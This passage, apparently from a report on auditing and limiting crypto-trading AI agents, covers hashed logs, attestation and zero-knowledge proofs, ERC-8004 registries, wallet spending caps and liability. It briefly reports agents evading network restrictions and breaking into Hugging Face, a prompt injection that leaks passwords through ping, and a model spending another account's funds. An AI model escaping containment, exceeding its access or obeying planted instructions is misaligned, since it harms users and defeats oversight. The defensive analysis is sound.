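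A plain hash does not hide text that is easy to guess. DX Terminal Pro's agents could choose only to buy, sell or observe, so anyone who saw a hash of that single word could hash all three options and find the match. The recorder can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing and revealing that number only together with the record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft log format, relies heavily on hashes of inputs, outputs and reasoning and states that its content hash cannot be reversed, which is true for a long prompt but misleading for a short answer.

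Agent Flight Recorder lets an auditor read selected records. It calculates a key for each batch from one master secret, then uses the batch key to calculate a separate key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot work out the rest. However, a court or anyone else who obtains the batch key can read every event in the batch.

This is more useful to a customer with one bad trade than to someone investigating herding, such as the rush into FEET. Investigating herding requires records from many customers. An auditor with wide access to the records and a duty to keep them confidential could do it, while a public release would expose everyone's instructions.

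Privacy law may also require a company to erase a customer's data, which seems incompatible with a log that nobody can alter. *aiAuthZ* resolves this by keeping the sensitive text outside the chain, which covers only hashes of the content and the decisions. A company can therefore erase the text and still verify the chain. The system also records the erasure.

Sharif's solution is weaker. A company replaces the deleted record with a "tombstone". This breaks the chain at that point, but the tombstone carries the old record's hash so that checking software will accept the break. A dishonest company could replace any embarrassing record this way and cite privacy. An auditor would see that a record had been deleted, but could not check whether a customer had requested the deletion.

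### The state of the draft standards

Several of these formats are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. A draft has more standing once an IETF working group adopts it, as happened with AIMS, a draft on identity and permissions for agents.

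Outside the IETF, the most advanced draft standard is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. It reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), and Zhao found it still at that stage in September. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) may be more relevant to payments because it aims to connect a user's intent with the permission given and the action taken.

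| Proposal | Status in early October 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Logging of events in AI systems of all kinds |
| prEN 18229-1 | European draft, under approval | Logging; the European counterpart to the ISO standard |
| AIMS | IETF working-group draft | Agent identity and permissions, with seven minimum audit fields |
| Sharif | Individual draft, expires 19 February 2027 | A record format with a hash chain and optional signatures |
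| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Draft, expires 19 November 2026 | Links between intent, delegation, permission and execution |
| Emirdag | Draft, expires 15 October 2026 | Execution records that an independent party holds |
| Hood | Draft, expires 27 November 2026 | An agent's creation, changes of status and revocation |

These efforts are far from recording reasons. The AIMS fields, as Munoz lists them in a related draft, cover only the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action and whether it was authorised, the time, the security state, and any later revocation. Zhao adds that the fields omit the action's details, such as the recipient. The ledger records those details for a completed crypto payment, but not for one that the harness rejected.

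Sharif's draft has the most detailed format of these. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it requires the recorder to write one record before any action that moves money and another afterwards. This would help a great deal after a loss, because a reason recorded before the action can't have been invented later as an excuse. However, the recorder itself fills in the time of each record. To prove that the first record came before the payment, the deployer would need an outside timestamp or would have to publish the root in an earlier block than the payment.

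The draft is less reliable on the law and on other standards. It describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, although its ISO title refers to logging. It also gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duty for high-risk systems, while Zhao reports that a July amendment moved the earliest date to December 2027. A company should not treat the draft's compliance tables as legal advice.

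Sharif's format includes only an optional hash of the agent's reasoning and forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit record. A company may keep the original text in a separate system, but the draft does not require this. A log could therefore follow every mandatory rule in the draft without containing anything about why the agent chose a trade.

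## Proving which program made a decision

A log with an intact hash chain can still identify the wrong decision-maker. The harness writes the model's name into each record as ordinary text, so a record may list Qwen3-235B as the source of a trade that a cheaper model or a person chose. A deployer might falsify the name to save money by running a small model while charging for a leading one, or to blame the agent after selling a customer's tokens to a friend below the market price.

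To rule this out, a deployer has to prove a statement of the form

y = f_θ(x, r)

Here f is the procedure that runs the model, θ is the model's weights, x is the prompt, r is the random seed (the number that determines which words the software samples) and y is the output, including the proposed trade. Before any dispute, the deployer publishes commitments to the weights and the prompt. A commitment is a hash, usually with a random number mixed in, that fixes a value without revealing it. The deployer can then support the statement by using special hardware, using cryptography or letting somebody rerun the model.

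### Enclaves and attestation

An AI agent can use an enclave, a protected area of a processor. Whoever operates the machine can start and stop the program inside, but should not be able to read or alter it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a separation of roles in which one company runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it and the customer controls the data.

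1. The deployer loads the harness into the enclave, and the processor hashes the code. This hash is the program's measurement.
2. The program creates the wallet's private key inside the enclave and never releases it.
3. The processor issues an attestation, a signed statement that contains the measurement and the wallet's address. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the signature came from a genuine chip.
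4. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurement with one calculated from the published code, and confirms that the disputed transaction came from the attested address.

Because the key never leaves the enclave, nobody can trade from that wallet by hand unless the program has a command for it. A single attestation therefore covers every transaction from the address, although somebody still has to read the code to check that it has no such command.

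Oasis, a blockchain network of machines with enclaves, already runs crypto agents this way. Marino and Juels report that developers can deploy ElizaOS agents on it that can trade on Ethereum, and that at least one company uses it to develop agents for finance based on smart contracts. They also warn that an agent on a decentralised network may be impossible to disable. The protection that prevents a deployer from faking a trade can also prevent an honest deployer from halting a faulty agent, unless the code includes a stop command.

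If the enclave contains only the harness, the attestation does not cover the model. The harness can show that an answer came from Anthropic's servers, for example, but the customer has to trust Anthropic about which model wrote it. To prove which model wrote the answer, the deployer would have to run the model in an enclave too, which requires access to its weights and, for a large model, graphics processors that can issue attestations.

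Allen and colleagues call enclaves a highly efficient way to validate a model's computation, because the verifier only has to check a signature. They add that trusted computing already helps build nearly half of Ethereum's blocks.

Enclaves are weaker against an attacker with physical access to the hardware. In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on them, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. TEE.fail works against the newest Intel and AMD products, using equipment that costs under $1,000. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers said that in some cases they extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, and that Intel and AMD published advisories in response.

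Anyone with a stolen attestation key can sign a false statement that a program ran. The customer's main worry is the deployer, who may own the machine and keep it in their own office. An attestation from a large cloud company's data centre is more credible, but only because the customer trusts that company to keep the deployer away from the hardware.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output

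A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a computation is correct without seeing the private data in it. The deployer feeds the weights, the prompt and the output into software that produces a short proof. The verifier then runs a quick check on the proof, the output and the commitments to the weights and the prompt. If the committed model did not produce that output from the committed prompt, the check fails except with negligible probability. A smart contract can run this check and release a payment only if it passes.

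The verifier relies on the cryptography and on the proof software being free of errors, but doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. The verifier also has to know that the commitment is to the right model. For an open-weight model such as Qwen3-235B, anyone can hash the published weights and compare the result with the commitment. For a closed model such as Claude, only its developer could produce the proof, and outsiders would have to take the developer's word that the committed weights belong to the named model.

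The main drawback is that proofs take a long time to produce. Proof systems work with whole numbers and turn each step of the model's calculation into equations that the prover must satisfy. Multiplication fits this format well, but other functions that language models use constantly, such as the one that converts scores into probabilities, need many more equations. According to Allen and colleagues, producing a proof takes orders of magnitude longer than running the model. They describe DeepProve, a system that can prove a language model's full computation, as early-stage infrastructure.

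Suppose that one call to a trading agent's model takes five seconds and that proving it takes 1,000 times as long (both figures are invented). The proof would take 83 minutes, while DX Terminal Pro's agents made a decision about every five minutes. Even at 100 times, the proof would take more than eight minutes, so an agent that decides this often could not prove each decision before acting on it.

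But the deployer may only need to publish the commitments at the time of the trade, then produce a proof if a customer disputes the trade. Waiting 83 minutes for evidence about one disputed trade is acceptable. This works only if the deployer has kept the weights, prompt and seed, and someone can compel it to produce the proof.

Developers can also limit proofs to a smaller model that controls payments. Allen and colleagues describe a demonstration by NovaNet in which an agent runs a machine-learning model to decide whether to authorise a payment. A system called Jolt Atlas proves that the model ran correctly, and a hash of the proof goes on a blockchain. The proof is good evidence about the authorisation, but gives no evidence about why a language model proposed the payment, if one did.

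A proof may also cover a slightly different model from the one customers know. Most systems round a model's numbers to make its computation easier to prove, and the rounded model can give a different answer. The deployer therefore has to trade on the rounded model's output for the proof to cover the decision that was carried out.

An alternative that needs less computation, the statistical proof, checks only a random sample of the model's calculations. The model's provider commits to the weights once, and for each answer also commits to all the intermediate values. The verifier picks one output value at random and traces a path back through the layers, checking the arithmetic at each step. The method adds only milliseconds to the provider's work. According to Allen and colleagues, it gives strong guarantees against a provider who secretly runs a different model, but not yet against one who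 fabricates the intermediate values. It could therefore expose a deployer who saves money by using a small model, but might miss one who chooses a trade by hand and invents a computation to match.

### Running the model again

In the simplest check, the deployer hands over the weights, prompt, seed and claimed output, and the verifier runs the model and compares the results. This needs no special hardware or proofs, but it takes about as much computation as the original run, and the deployer has to show the verifier the prompt. A user who can't run a large model has to trust someone else to do the check.

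Some blockchain systems reduce that trust with deposits. The deployer posts a result and a deposit, and others have a limited time to challenge the result. If somebody does, both sides commit to every intermediate state of their computations, and a smart contract compares the states at the midpoint. If they match, the error is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. The contract keeps halving the disputed part until one step remains, which it can check itself. A computation of a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds. The side that was wrong loses its deposit, but this does not reverse a trade that has already settled.

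Arbitrum and Optimism, two networks built on Ethereum, use this method for ordinary transactions. It suits language models less well, partly because two runs can differ even when nobody cheats. Fixing the seed removes the deliberate randomness in choosing words, but computers also round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three significant digits, then 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

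Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the hardware and software, so the results can differ slightly. These differences are usually too small to matter. But if "buy" and "observe" have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which word the model writes, and everything after it may change too. A verifier who reruns the model and gets a different trade can't immediately tell whether the deployer lied.

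Researchers are trying two remedies. RepOps, a software library from a project called Verde, fixes the order of the additions so that different processors give exactly the same result. TAO lets each processor work in its usual way and accepts small differences, within limits based on rounding theory and on measurements of real hardware. TAO seems easier to adopt because it does not constrain the hardware, but if "buy" and "observe" are nearly tied, both answers could fall within the permitted error, and a deployer could defend either. For disputed trades, exact repetition is preferable if it is practical for the deployer. Allen and colleagues consider it an open question which approach adds the least overhead.

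A successful rerun also does not show that the deployer ran the model only once. Suppose a deployer wants to sell a token, and the model proposes the sale in 10% of runs. If the deployer tries 22 different seeds, there is a 90% chance that at least one output will recommend the sale. The deployer can log that run and discard the rest. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs have the same weakness if the deployer can restart the program unnoticed. The concern is realistic because the newer models that Barton and colleagues tested often made a different choice when given the same prompt again. One defence is to derive the seed from a public value that appears only after the deployer has committed to the prompt, such as the hash of the next block.

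### ERC-8004 and what registration shows

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed an Ethereum standard with three smart-contract registries where someone dealing with an unfamiliar agent could look up evidence about it.

| Registry | What it holds | Who supplies the information |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number for each agent and a link to a file with its name, description and service addresses | The agent's owner |
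| Reputation | Ratings of the agent | Clients, or anyone posing as one |
| Validation | Scores from 0 to 100 for particular pieces of work | A validator that the agent's owner selects |

Only the Validation Registry is meant to hold evidence about a particular computation. A validator could check an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof, or rerun the job, and then record a score. This registry is also the least developed of the three. The other two have run on Ethereum since 29 January 2026, but QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs*, updated on 26 April, listed the Validation Registry only on test networks, because the working group was still finalising how to handle attestations. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no live version by 13 May. The standard was still a draft in July, according to 0G Labs (2026), which has deployed the other two registries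 on its own network.

Gong argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, model or software version, wallet authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. But the registration file has no mandatory field for the model, the operator's legal name or the permitted tasks, and the owner can change the file at any time. The registration is also a token that the owner can sell, and the ratings stay attached to the agent's number after a sale. Someone could therefore buy a well-rated agent and run a different model behind it.

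Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification says it can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities are "functional and non-malicious". A critic on the Ethereum Magicians forum called the standard fundamentally a registry of service endpoints (the addresses where programs offer services), which is a fair description of the parts now in use.

Many registrations do not lead to a service. Xiong and colleagues counted about 173,000 agents on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one live service address, or roughly 12,000 agents (7%) in total. By October 2026, registrations had grown to 941,317, of which 22% had a readable description file, according to the analytics site ASPERN.

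The ratings are an unreliable guide to honesty because they are cheap to fake. Submitting a rating on Base costs about $0.0027, so a thousand cost less than three dollars. The contract stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can use another wallet. Xiong and colleagues flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base as probable Sybils, meaning addresses that one party controls to pose as many people. After those reviewers' ratings were removed, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid ratings left. Across the three networks, at least 98.7% of ratings included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task.

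Validation scores could be much better evidence, but the owner chooses both the validator and the work to submit. An owner could have a friendly validator approve everything, or ask a strict one to check only the good trades. The specification lets readers filter scores by validator, so they can at least ignore validators they don't trust.

### A bad trade with valid proofs

Suppose all of this technology works perfectly, and a user tells an agent to buy a token called OTTER whenever it can do so at least 3% below the market price. The harness takes the market price from one small exchange, where OTTER last traded several hours ago at $3.00. The token has since fallen to $2.00 everywhere else. The agent offers to buy 1,000 tokens at $2.90 each, explaining that this is 3.3% below the market price. A seller accepts at once, and the user pays $2,900 for tokens worth $2,000.

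The user demands proof that the agent really made this decision, and the deployer supplies everything.

| Evidence | What it proves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the price's source | The $3.00 figure came from the named exchange | Valid |
| Enclave attestation | The published harness built the prompt and signed the order | Valid |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced the order and the reason from that prompt | Valid |
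| Rerun with the same seed | The same order results | Match |
| ERC-8004 validation | The validator approved the computation | 100 out of 100 |

None of these checks could reveal that the price was out of date. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle, the component that fetches outside data for a blockchain program, can prove where a figure came from but not that it is correct. The stated reason is part of the model's output, so the evidence shows that the model wrote it but not that it reflects why the model acted. Every proof would still be valid even if the model had bought OTTER largely because it favours animal names, as models in MEMEbench did.

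The proofs show the user that nobody placed the order by hand, swapped the model or altered the prompt, so the remaining dispute is about the deployer's decision to rely on a single exchange for the price. The harness could have rejected the order if it had compared that price with a second exchange's before signing.

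## Limits enforced before money moves

A few lines of code could have compared OTTER's price on two exchanges, regardless of why the agent chose the token. Most spending limits work the same way. If a user forbids payments above $500, software can reject a $900 payment whatever the agent's reasons. A user can therefore hold an agent to its mandate even when nobody can explain its choices, as long as something other than the model checks each transaction before it is signed.

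Gong separates explainability, which concerns why a model produced an output, from accountability, which concerns who is responsible for an action and what remedy exists when it does harm. An agent can give a good explanation for a payment it had no authority to make. It can also do harm while staying within its authority, if the user wrote a poor rule.

Software can check only the parts of a mandate that are written as exact rules. For example, a user might tell an agent to "tip people who make you laugh, up to $500 each and $2,000 a day, until the end of March." Code can check the amount, the day's total and the date, but not whether the recipient was funny. It would therefore allow any tip within those limits, even if the user later complained that the recipient wasn't funny.

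### The model as an untrusted component

An operating system treats the programs it runs as untrusted. When a program tries to open a file, the system checks the request against a list of permissions, regardless of what the file is for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the security company Gray Swan AI, Nvidia and several universities, proposes treating an agent's model the same way. The model may be mistaken, manipulated or pursuing the wrong goal, so its proposals should have no effect until a separate program, the reference monitor, has checked them against a written policy.

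This works only if every request goes through the monitor and the agent cannot alter the monitor or the policy. The policy should also grant only the access the task requires. The researchers accept that training can make models harder to deceive, but argue that persistent attackers still get through and that a model's behaviour can vary between runs. They also reject using a second language model as the monitor, because nobody can state precisely what it will permit and an attacker may deceive it too. With a written policy, an investigator can at least trace each approval or rejection to a rule.

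The paper supports its position by analysing eleven real attacks on products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot and identifying the principle that each one violated. The analysis did not include repairing the products and repeating the attacks. All eleven attacks involved information going where it should not, so they are only indirect evidence about payments.

Payments should be an easier case, though. The researchers' hardest unsolved problem is turning wishes such as "do not share sensitive data" into exact rules for agents that can use almost any tool. A crypto payment must end as a transaction with the recipient and amount in known positions, so code can compare them with a limit.

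One objection is that a capable enough agent will break out of any containment system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were running in internal tests with some safeguards switched off. They got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper replies that the restrictions had never covered every route, because the service could contact the internet on the agents' behalf. That seems right about this incident, but one could explain any breakout afterwards by pointing to a forgotten route. The reply is more convincing for wallets, because the code that guards a key can be short enough for a person to read in full.

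Many current agents lack this separation. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), agents built like OpenClaw, the framework behind Lobstar Wilde, often run the model, its tools and its memory with the same level of trust, and some of their rules are only sentences in a prompt. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that a model can exceed a budget stated in its prompt, whereas software that counts the model's calls can halt it. DX Terminal Pro's users had both kinds of control, in the Trade Size slider and the maximum trade amount.

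### The ordinary wallet permissions

The most common limit is a cap. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, lets the owner of an agent's wallet cap its transfers per transaction, day, week and month, and applies a default cap of 100 USDC a month if the owner sets none. The payments company Ripple also offers a lifetime cap and rolling caps, which count spending over the hours just before each transaction. Under a daily cap of $2,000 that resets at midnight, an agent can spend $2,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $2,000 ten minutes later, twice what a rolling cap of the same size would allow.

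Owners can also list the recipients, assets and contracts that an agent may use. Circle's contract list checks which contract the agent calls but not which spender it approves. A spender is an address that a token holder allows to take tokens from the holder's balance later, up to a set amount. An owner who permits the USDC contract therefore lets the agent approve any spender, unless a separate recipient rule restricts approvals. Existing approvals also remain valid after the owner sets new limits, and the spender can use them without going through Circle.

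An owner can keep the wallet's main key and give the agent a session key, which works only for certain actions and until a certain date. In MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)*, the agent's session account holds no tokens and can only use permissions the wallet's owner has granted. The underlying Ethereum Improvement Proposal includes a rule for when a permission expires. For agents that use Coinbase wallets through Amazon's cloud service, AWS lists grants of 7, 30, 60 or 90 days, with 30 as the default. Expiry protects well against an agent that its owner has forgotten about, but it does little to stop theft, which can take only minutes.

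Before signing a transaction, software can simulate it by running it on a copy of the current ledger and reporting how the balances would change. Alqithami considers thorough validation and simulation necessary because nobody can undo the real transaction. The harness can then compare the result with the action the model described. Mao and colleagues note that an agent may reason correctly about a trade and still get the units wrong when it builds the transaction. If Lobstar Wilde had misplaced a decimal point, this comparison would have shown a request for 52,439 tokens and 52.4 million leaving the wallet. It would not have caught the mistake Pash describes, in which the agent meant to send the whole balance.

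The ledger can also change between the simulation and the trade. In a sandwich attack, an attacker sees the agent's pending purchase, buys first to push up the price, and sells right after the agent buys at the higher price. A slippage limit cancels the trade if the price has moved too far. Mao and colleagues recommend such limits but warn that a very tight one will cancel many legitimate trades in a volatile market.

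A wallet can hold large payments for a day so that the owner has time to cancel, or require a person's approval above a threshold. A day's delay is reasonable for a payment to a new address but useless for a trade, because the price will have changed. The owner can also revoke the agent's access by canceling its session key, without moving the money. If the agent has the main key, the owner has to move everything to a new address before the agent or a thief takes it.

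These limits don't help if the agent can change them. Circle emails the owner a code to confirm each policy change, and warns owners never to give an agent unrestricted access to that inbox, because anyone who can read it can log in and change the spending rules. This is a realistic risk, since many people want an assistant specifically to read their email. The wallet company Cobo fixes an agent's spending limits once the agreement that contains them takes effect.

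### Rules for a contract and decisions for people

Gong recommends putting hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still apply if the rest of the agent's software goes wrong, and leaving questions of interpretation to systems and people off the blockchain. A smart contract wallet can enforce part of every permission.

| Permission | What a smart contract can enforce | What somebody has to decide elsewhere |
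|---|---|---|
| Cap | A maximum amount of a given token, per transaction or per period | What the token is worth in dollars |
| Permitted list | Exact addresses and assets | Whether a new recipient is honest |
| Expiring key | The date and time | How long the task should take |
| Simulation | A minimum amount that a trade must return | Whether the result is what the user wanted |
| Delay | The waiting period | Whether to cancel |
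| Human approval | A second signature above a threshold | Whether to sign |
| Revocation | Rejection of a cancelled key | When something has gone wrong |

Anyone can read the rules in a contract, which can reveal a firm's policies, and the rules can be rigid and expensive. A company such as Circle can keep the rules on its own servers, where they are private and easy to update. But the owner has to trust the company to apply them, and the rules cover only requests that pass through the company.

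### How much an agent can lose

Caps make it possible to calculate the worst case in advance:

maximum loss = cap per transaction × transactions per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

If an agent can send up to $500 per transaction and make 12 transactions an hour, it can send at most $12,000 in the 2 hours before anyone reacts. A daily cap of $2,000 lowers the maximum to that amount. At that pace, the agent would reach the daily cap with its fourth payment, within about 20 minutes. Few owners would notice a problem that quickly, so the daily cap protects them better than watching the agent themselves.

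The bound holds only if every way of moving money, including approvals, counts towards the caps and the agent cannot borrow. A daily cap that resets at midnight would allow $4,000 if the two hours included midnight.

The time until somebody stops the agent is the hardest figure to estimate. OpenAI took 91 days to discover that its research model had spent another account's test ether. In that time, an agent with a daily cap of $2,000 could lose $182,000. Only a lifetime cap or a smaller wallet balance limits the total loss regardless of when somebody notices.

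### A $500 cap on Lobstar Wilde

Suppose Pash had set a cap of $500 per transfer, in code that Lobstar Wilde could not change. The wallet would have allowed the tip the agent was asked for, roughly $320. It would have rejected the transfer the agent actually made, which was worth $250,000 at the lower valuation, 500 times the cap. People still disagree about the cause, but the cap would have blocked the transfer whether the agent misplaced a decimal point, forgot its allocation or did bad arithmetic. It would also have blocked a staged transfer unless Pash first lifted the cap, which would have left a public record if the cap was in a smart contract.

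But the cap would have needed a price for LOBSTAR, a token only days old. Some real products would have missed the transfer because their limits don't price every token. Circle's caps count only two stablecoins, USDC and the euro-based EURC. One of Coinbase's rules compares a limit with the transaction's "value" field, which contains only ether and is normally zero when an agent sends a token. An owner who copied Coinbase's sample rule limiting transactions to 1 ether might believe it covered everything in the wallet. Coinbase also has a rule based on the dollar market value of the assets a transaction moves, and Pash would have needed something like it for Solana.

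The price could have come from the exchange where LOBSTAR traded. A rough price would have been enough, because the transfer would have gone through only if the price were 500 times too low. A missing price is more dangerous, because carelessly written software may treat it as zero and approve any amount. Ripple's *Manage policies via the console* describes a safer default, in which the wallet rejects outgoing transfers of any asset without a limit.

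Pash could also have capped each transfer at 100,000 LOBSTAR, which would have required no price data. The cap's value would have risen from $380 to $1,100 as the token's price rose from $0.0038 to about $0.011. This limit is crude but good enough to stop a thousandfold error.

If the transfer had been rejected, an agent that believed it owed the stranger 52 million tokens could have tried again with 500 smaller transfers. A daily cap of $2,000 would have stopped the agent after four transfers.

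### Losses that pass every check

An agent can lose everything through permitted trades. DX Terminal Pro's agents could not send funds to strangers or buy tokens outside the list, and the typical vault still lost about half its value. If a user caps each purchase at 25% of the remaining money and the agent buys eight tokens that all become worthless, a tenth of the money is left. Circle warns customers who run autonomous trading strategies to start with small amounts. A contract could halt the agent once the account has fallen by, say, 20%, but it would need reliable prices and might act just before a recovery.

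Small losses can also add up while each one stays below the cap. Ripple advises customers not to rely on per-transaction caps and to add rolling limits, which catch a rapid series of payments but not slow losses. An agent that pointlessly traded its full daily cap of $2,000 and paid DX Terminal Pro's 2.3% fee would lose $46 a day. That would use up a $10,000 account in about seven months without breaking a rule.

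Limits on single agents also cannot prevent herding. Mao and colleagues note that every agent may act within its authority while their combined trades do harm, as could happen in a rush like the one into FEET. They suggest market-wide measures, such as automatic trading halts.

Human approval may fill these gaps, because a person can judge what a rule cannot, but people may also approve requests they do not understand. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this risk under the heading "human weak link", and two of its eleven cases involved a human failure of some kind. The paper does not measure how often people approve carelessly, which would be the most useful figure for anyone choosing an approval threshold.

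Approving every action in DX Terminal Pro would have meant about four requests a day for each vault, since its 300,000 actions come to about 86 per vault over three weeks. Four a day is manageable, but the requests would arrive at any hour, and a user who had approved 80 sensible trades would probably not study the next one closely. A high threshold for approval keeps requests rare enough for users to examine each one. The request should show the simulated change in balances, because a summary written by the agent would repeat any mistake the agent had made. Even then, the user in the OTTER example would have seen an offer of $2,900 for 1,000 tokens and would have had to look up the price to find the problem.

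Exceptions are another weakness. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running ping, which tests a network connection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how hidden instructions in a file could make the agent use ping to leak passwords. Ripple lists several operations that its wallet policies do not cover, including transfers that a user authorises with a passkey, so an owner should find out whether the agent can use any of them.

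### What tight limits cost

A limit can also prevent the agent from doing its job. Suppose a user wants an agent to sell a $50,000 position if the market crashes. With a cap of $500 per trade and 12 trades an hour, the sale would take more than eight hours. With a daily cap of $2,000, it would take 25 days. The user could lose far more from this delay than from a faulty agent.

The solution for trading is to restrict where the agent can send money instead of how much it can move, as DX Terminal Pro did for users who left the maximum trade at 100%. An agent that pays or tips strangers needs freedom to choose recipients and a tight cap on amounts. An agent that does both should have a separate wallet for each.

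Pash objects to restrictions for a different reason. According to the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua, he advised developers to avoid restrictive guardrails if they want agents that don't seem soulless. Some evidence supports him. Lobstar Wilde attracted an audience because it behaved unpredictably, and by Pash's account the attention from its biggest mistake earned more in trading fees than he had put into the wallet. A $500 cap would have prevented both the mistake and that income, but few people who give an agent their savings want to risk them for a chance at fame.

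His advice is also mainly about what to write in a prompt, and a wallet cap does not have to be in the prompt. With a cap, the agent could still have read Bataille, mocked beggars and given away tokens, but the cap would have blocked any transfer above the limit. ITC.ua reports that after the incident the agent kept giving users about $500 in tokens for completing tasks and sending photos or videos as proof. A cap slightly above $500 would have allowed all of those payments.

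## Who bears the loss

Spending limits reduce losses, but the user, who owned the funds, usually bears those that still occur. To recover the money, the user has to find another party with a legal duty to pay, prove the claim and collect payment.

Up to seven parties can be involved in one bad payment, though one person may fill several roles. Pash, for example, was both the user and the deployer of Lobstar Wilde.

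| Party | What they could have foreseen | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| User | That an agent can misread a loose instruction | Put less money in the wallet and set caps |
| Deployer | Published attacks on similar agents | Restrict recipients and watch the agent |
| Harness author | Confused units, lost memories and strangers' text in the prompt | Compare each action with its simulated result |
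| Model developer | That planted instructions sometimes work, but not this payment | Train the model to resist them |
| Platform | That customers will connect faulty agents | Enforce the customer's limits |
| Attacker | The loss itself | Not steal |
| Recipient | Sometimes, that the sender has made a mistake | Return the money |

### What the platforms leave with the customer

In 2026, Finder, a personal-finance site, compared the disclosures of five American platforms that let AI agents trade for ordinary customers. All five leave the risk of a bad investment decision with the customer.

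| Platform | What the customer accepts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | All risk from the agent's trades; Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agent | Separate account, a notification for each trade, and support staff who can compare the instruction with what the agent did |
| Public | Sole responsibility for judging the strategy and checking the instructions | The customer approves each agent before it starts |
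| SoFi, through Composer | The final decision on every trade | The customer sets the rules and can test them on past prices |
| Coinbase for Agents | Full responsibility for trading | Separate sub-account, with limits on capital, assets and trade size |
| Webull | Sole responsibility for checking orders; Webull accepts no liability for AI-directed decisions | No separate account in its disclosures |

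According to Coinbase's launch announcement, an agent could also use the customer's main account, so the arrangement is less reassuring than this table suggests. SoFi's product may not be an agent as this report uses the term, since the customer sets its trading rules in advance.

These disclosures deal with decisions that turn out badly, so they are a weaker defence for a platform that fails to do its own job. Suppose a customer caps trades at $500 and the platform executes one for $900. To win a claim for breach of contract, the customer has to prove that the platform had agreed to enforce the cap, that the cap was in force, and that the breach caused a loss. The main evidence would be the terms, a dated copy of the settings and the log of the platform's checks, and the agent's reasons for the trade would hardly matter.

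A disclosure on a website may not be part of the contract. Quoine, a Singapore exchange, had posted a risk statement reserving the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant" price. According to the trial judgment, published by eLitigation (2019), the statement did not change the customers' contract because it was on a separate page, it looked like a summary of risks, and Quoine had not told customers that it contained new terms. A customer could make the same argument about a disclaimer that appears only on a help page.

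According to Finder, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per brokerage customer, including at most $250,000 in cash, when a broker fails and assets are missing. It does not cover a customer whose AI agent bought the wrong thing through a solvent broker. In June a committee of the US House of Representatives asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whether a broker's obligations still apply when somebody else's AI places the trade. Finder had found no public reply.

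### Quoine v B2C2

In the closest precedent, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled on trades that programs had made around midnight with nobody watching. Quoine ran the exchange and placed about 98% of its market-making orders, the standing offers that let other customers trade at any time. A program set these orders using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which then stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have reported the failure was switched off.

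Over the next six days the remaining orders ran out. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated, from the few prices left, that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which came from a trading firm called B2C2. B2C2's software had found too few orders to work with, so it used its fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

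B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the going rate. One of the two customers on the other side of the trades had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange, Quoine, had sold about 3,000 on its behalf. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made a filled order irreversible.

Quoine's main defence was mistake. A contract normally binds a person who made a mistake in agreeing to it, unless the other side knew that the person was mistaken about a basic term. Singapore's courts had applied this exception to a shop that advertised a $3,854 printer online for $66. Buyers who knew the price was wrong had ordered hundreds but could not enforce the sales. In Quoine's case, though, no human knew about the trades until they were over, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

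Four of the five judges decided the case on the programmer's knowledge, because both sides had used deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The majority asked whether Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote most of its software, knew at any point between programming it and the trades that only somebody making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set the price to exploit that. The trial judge had believed Boonen's explanation that the price was mainly meant to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in an empty market. Boonen had also lowered it twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10.

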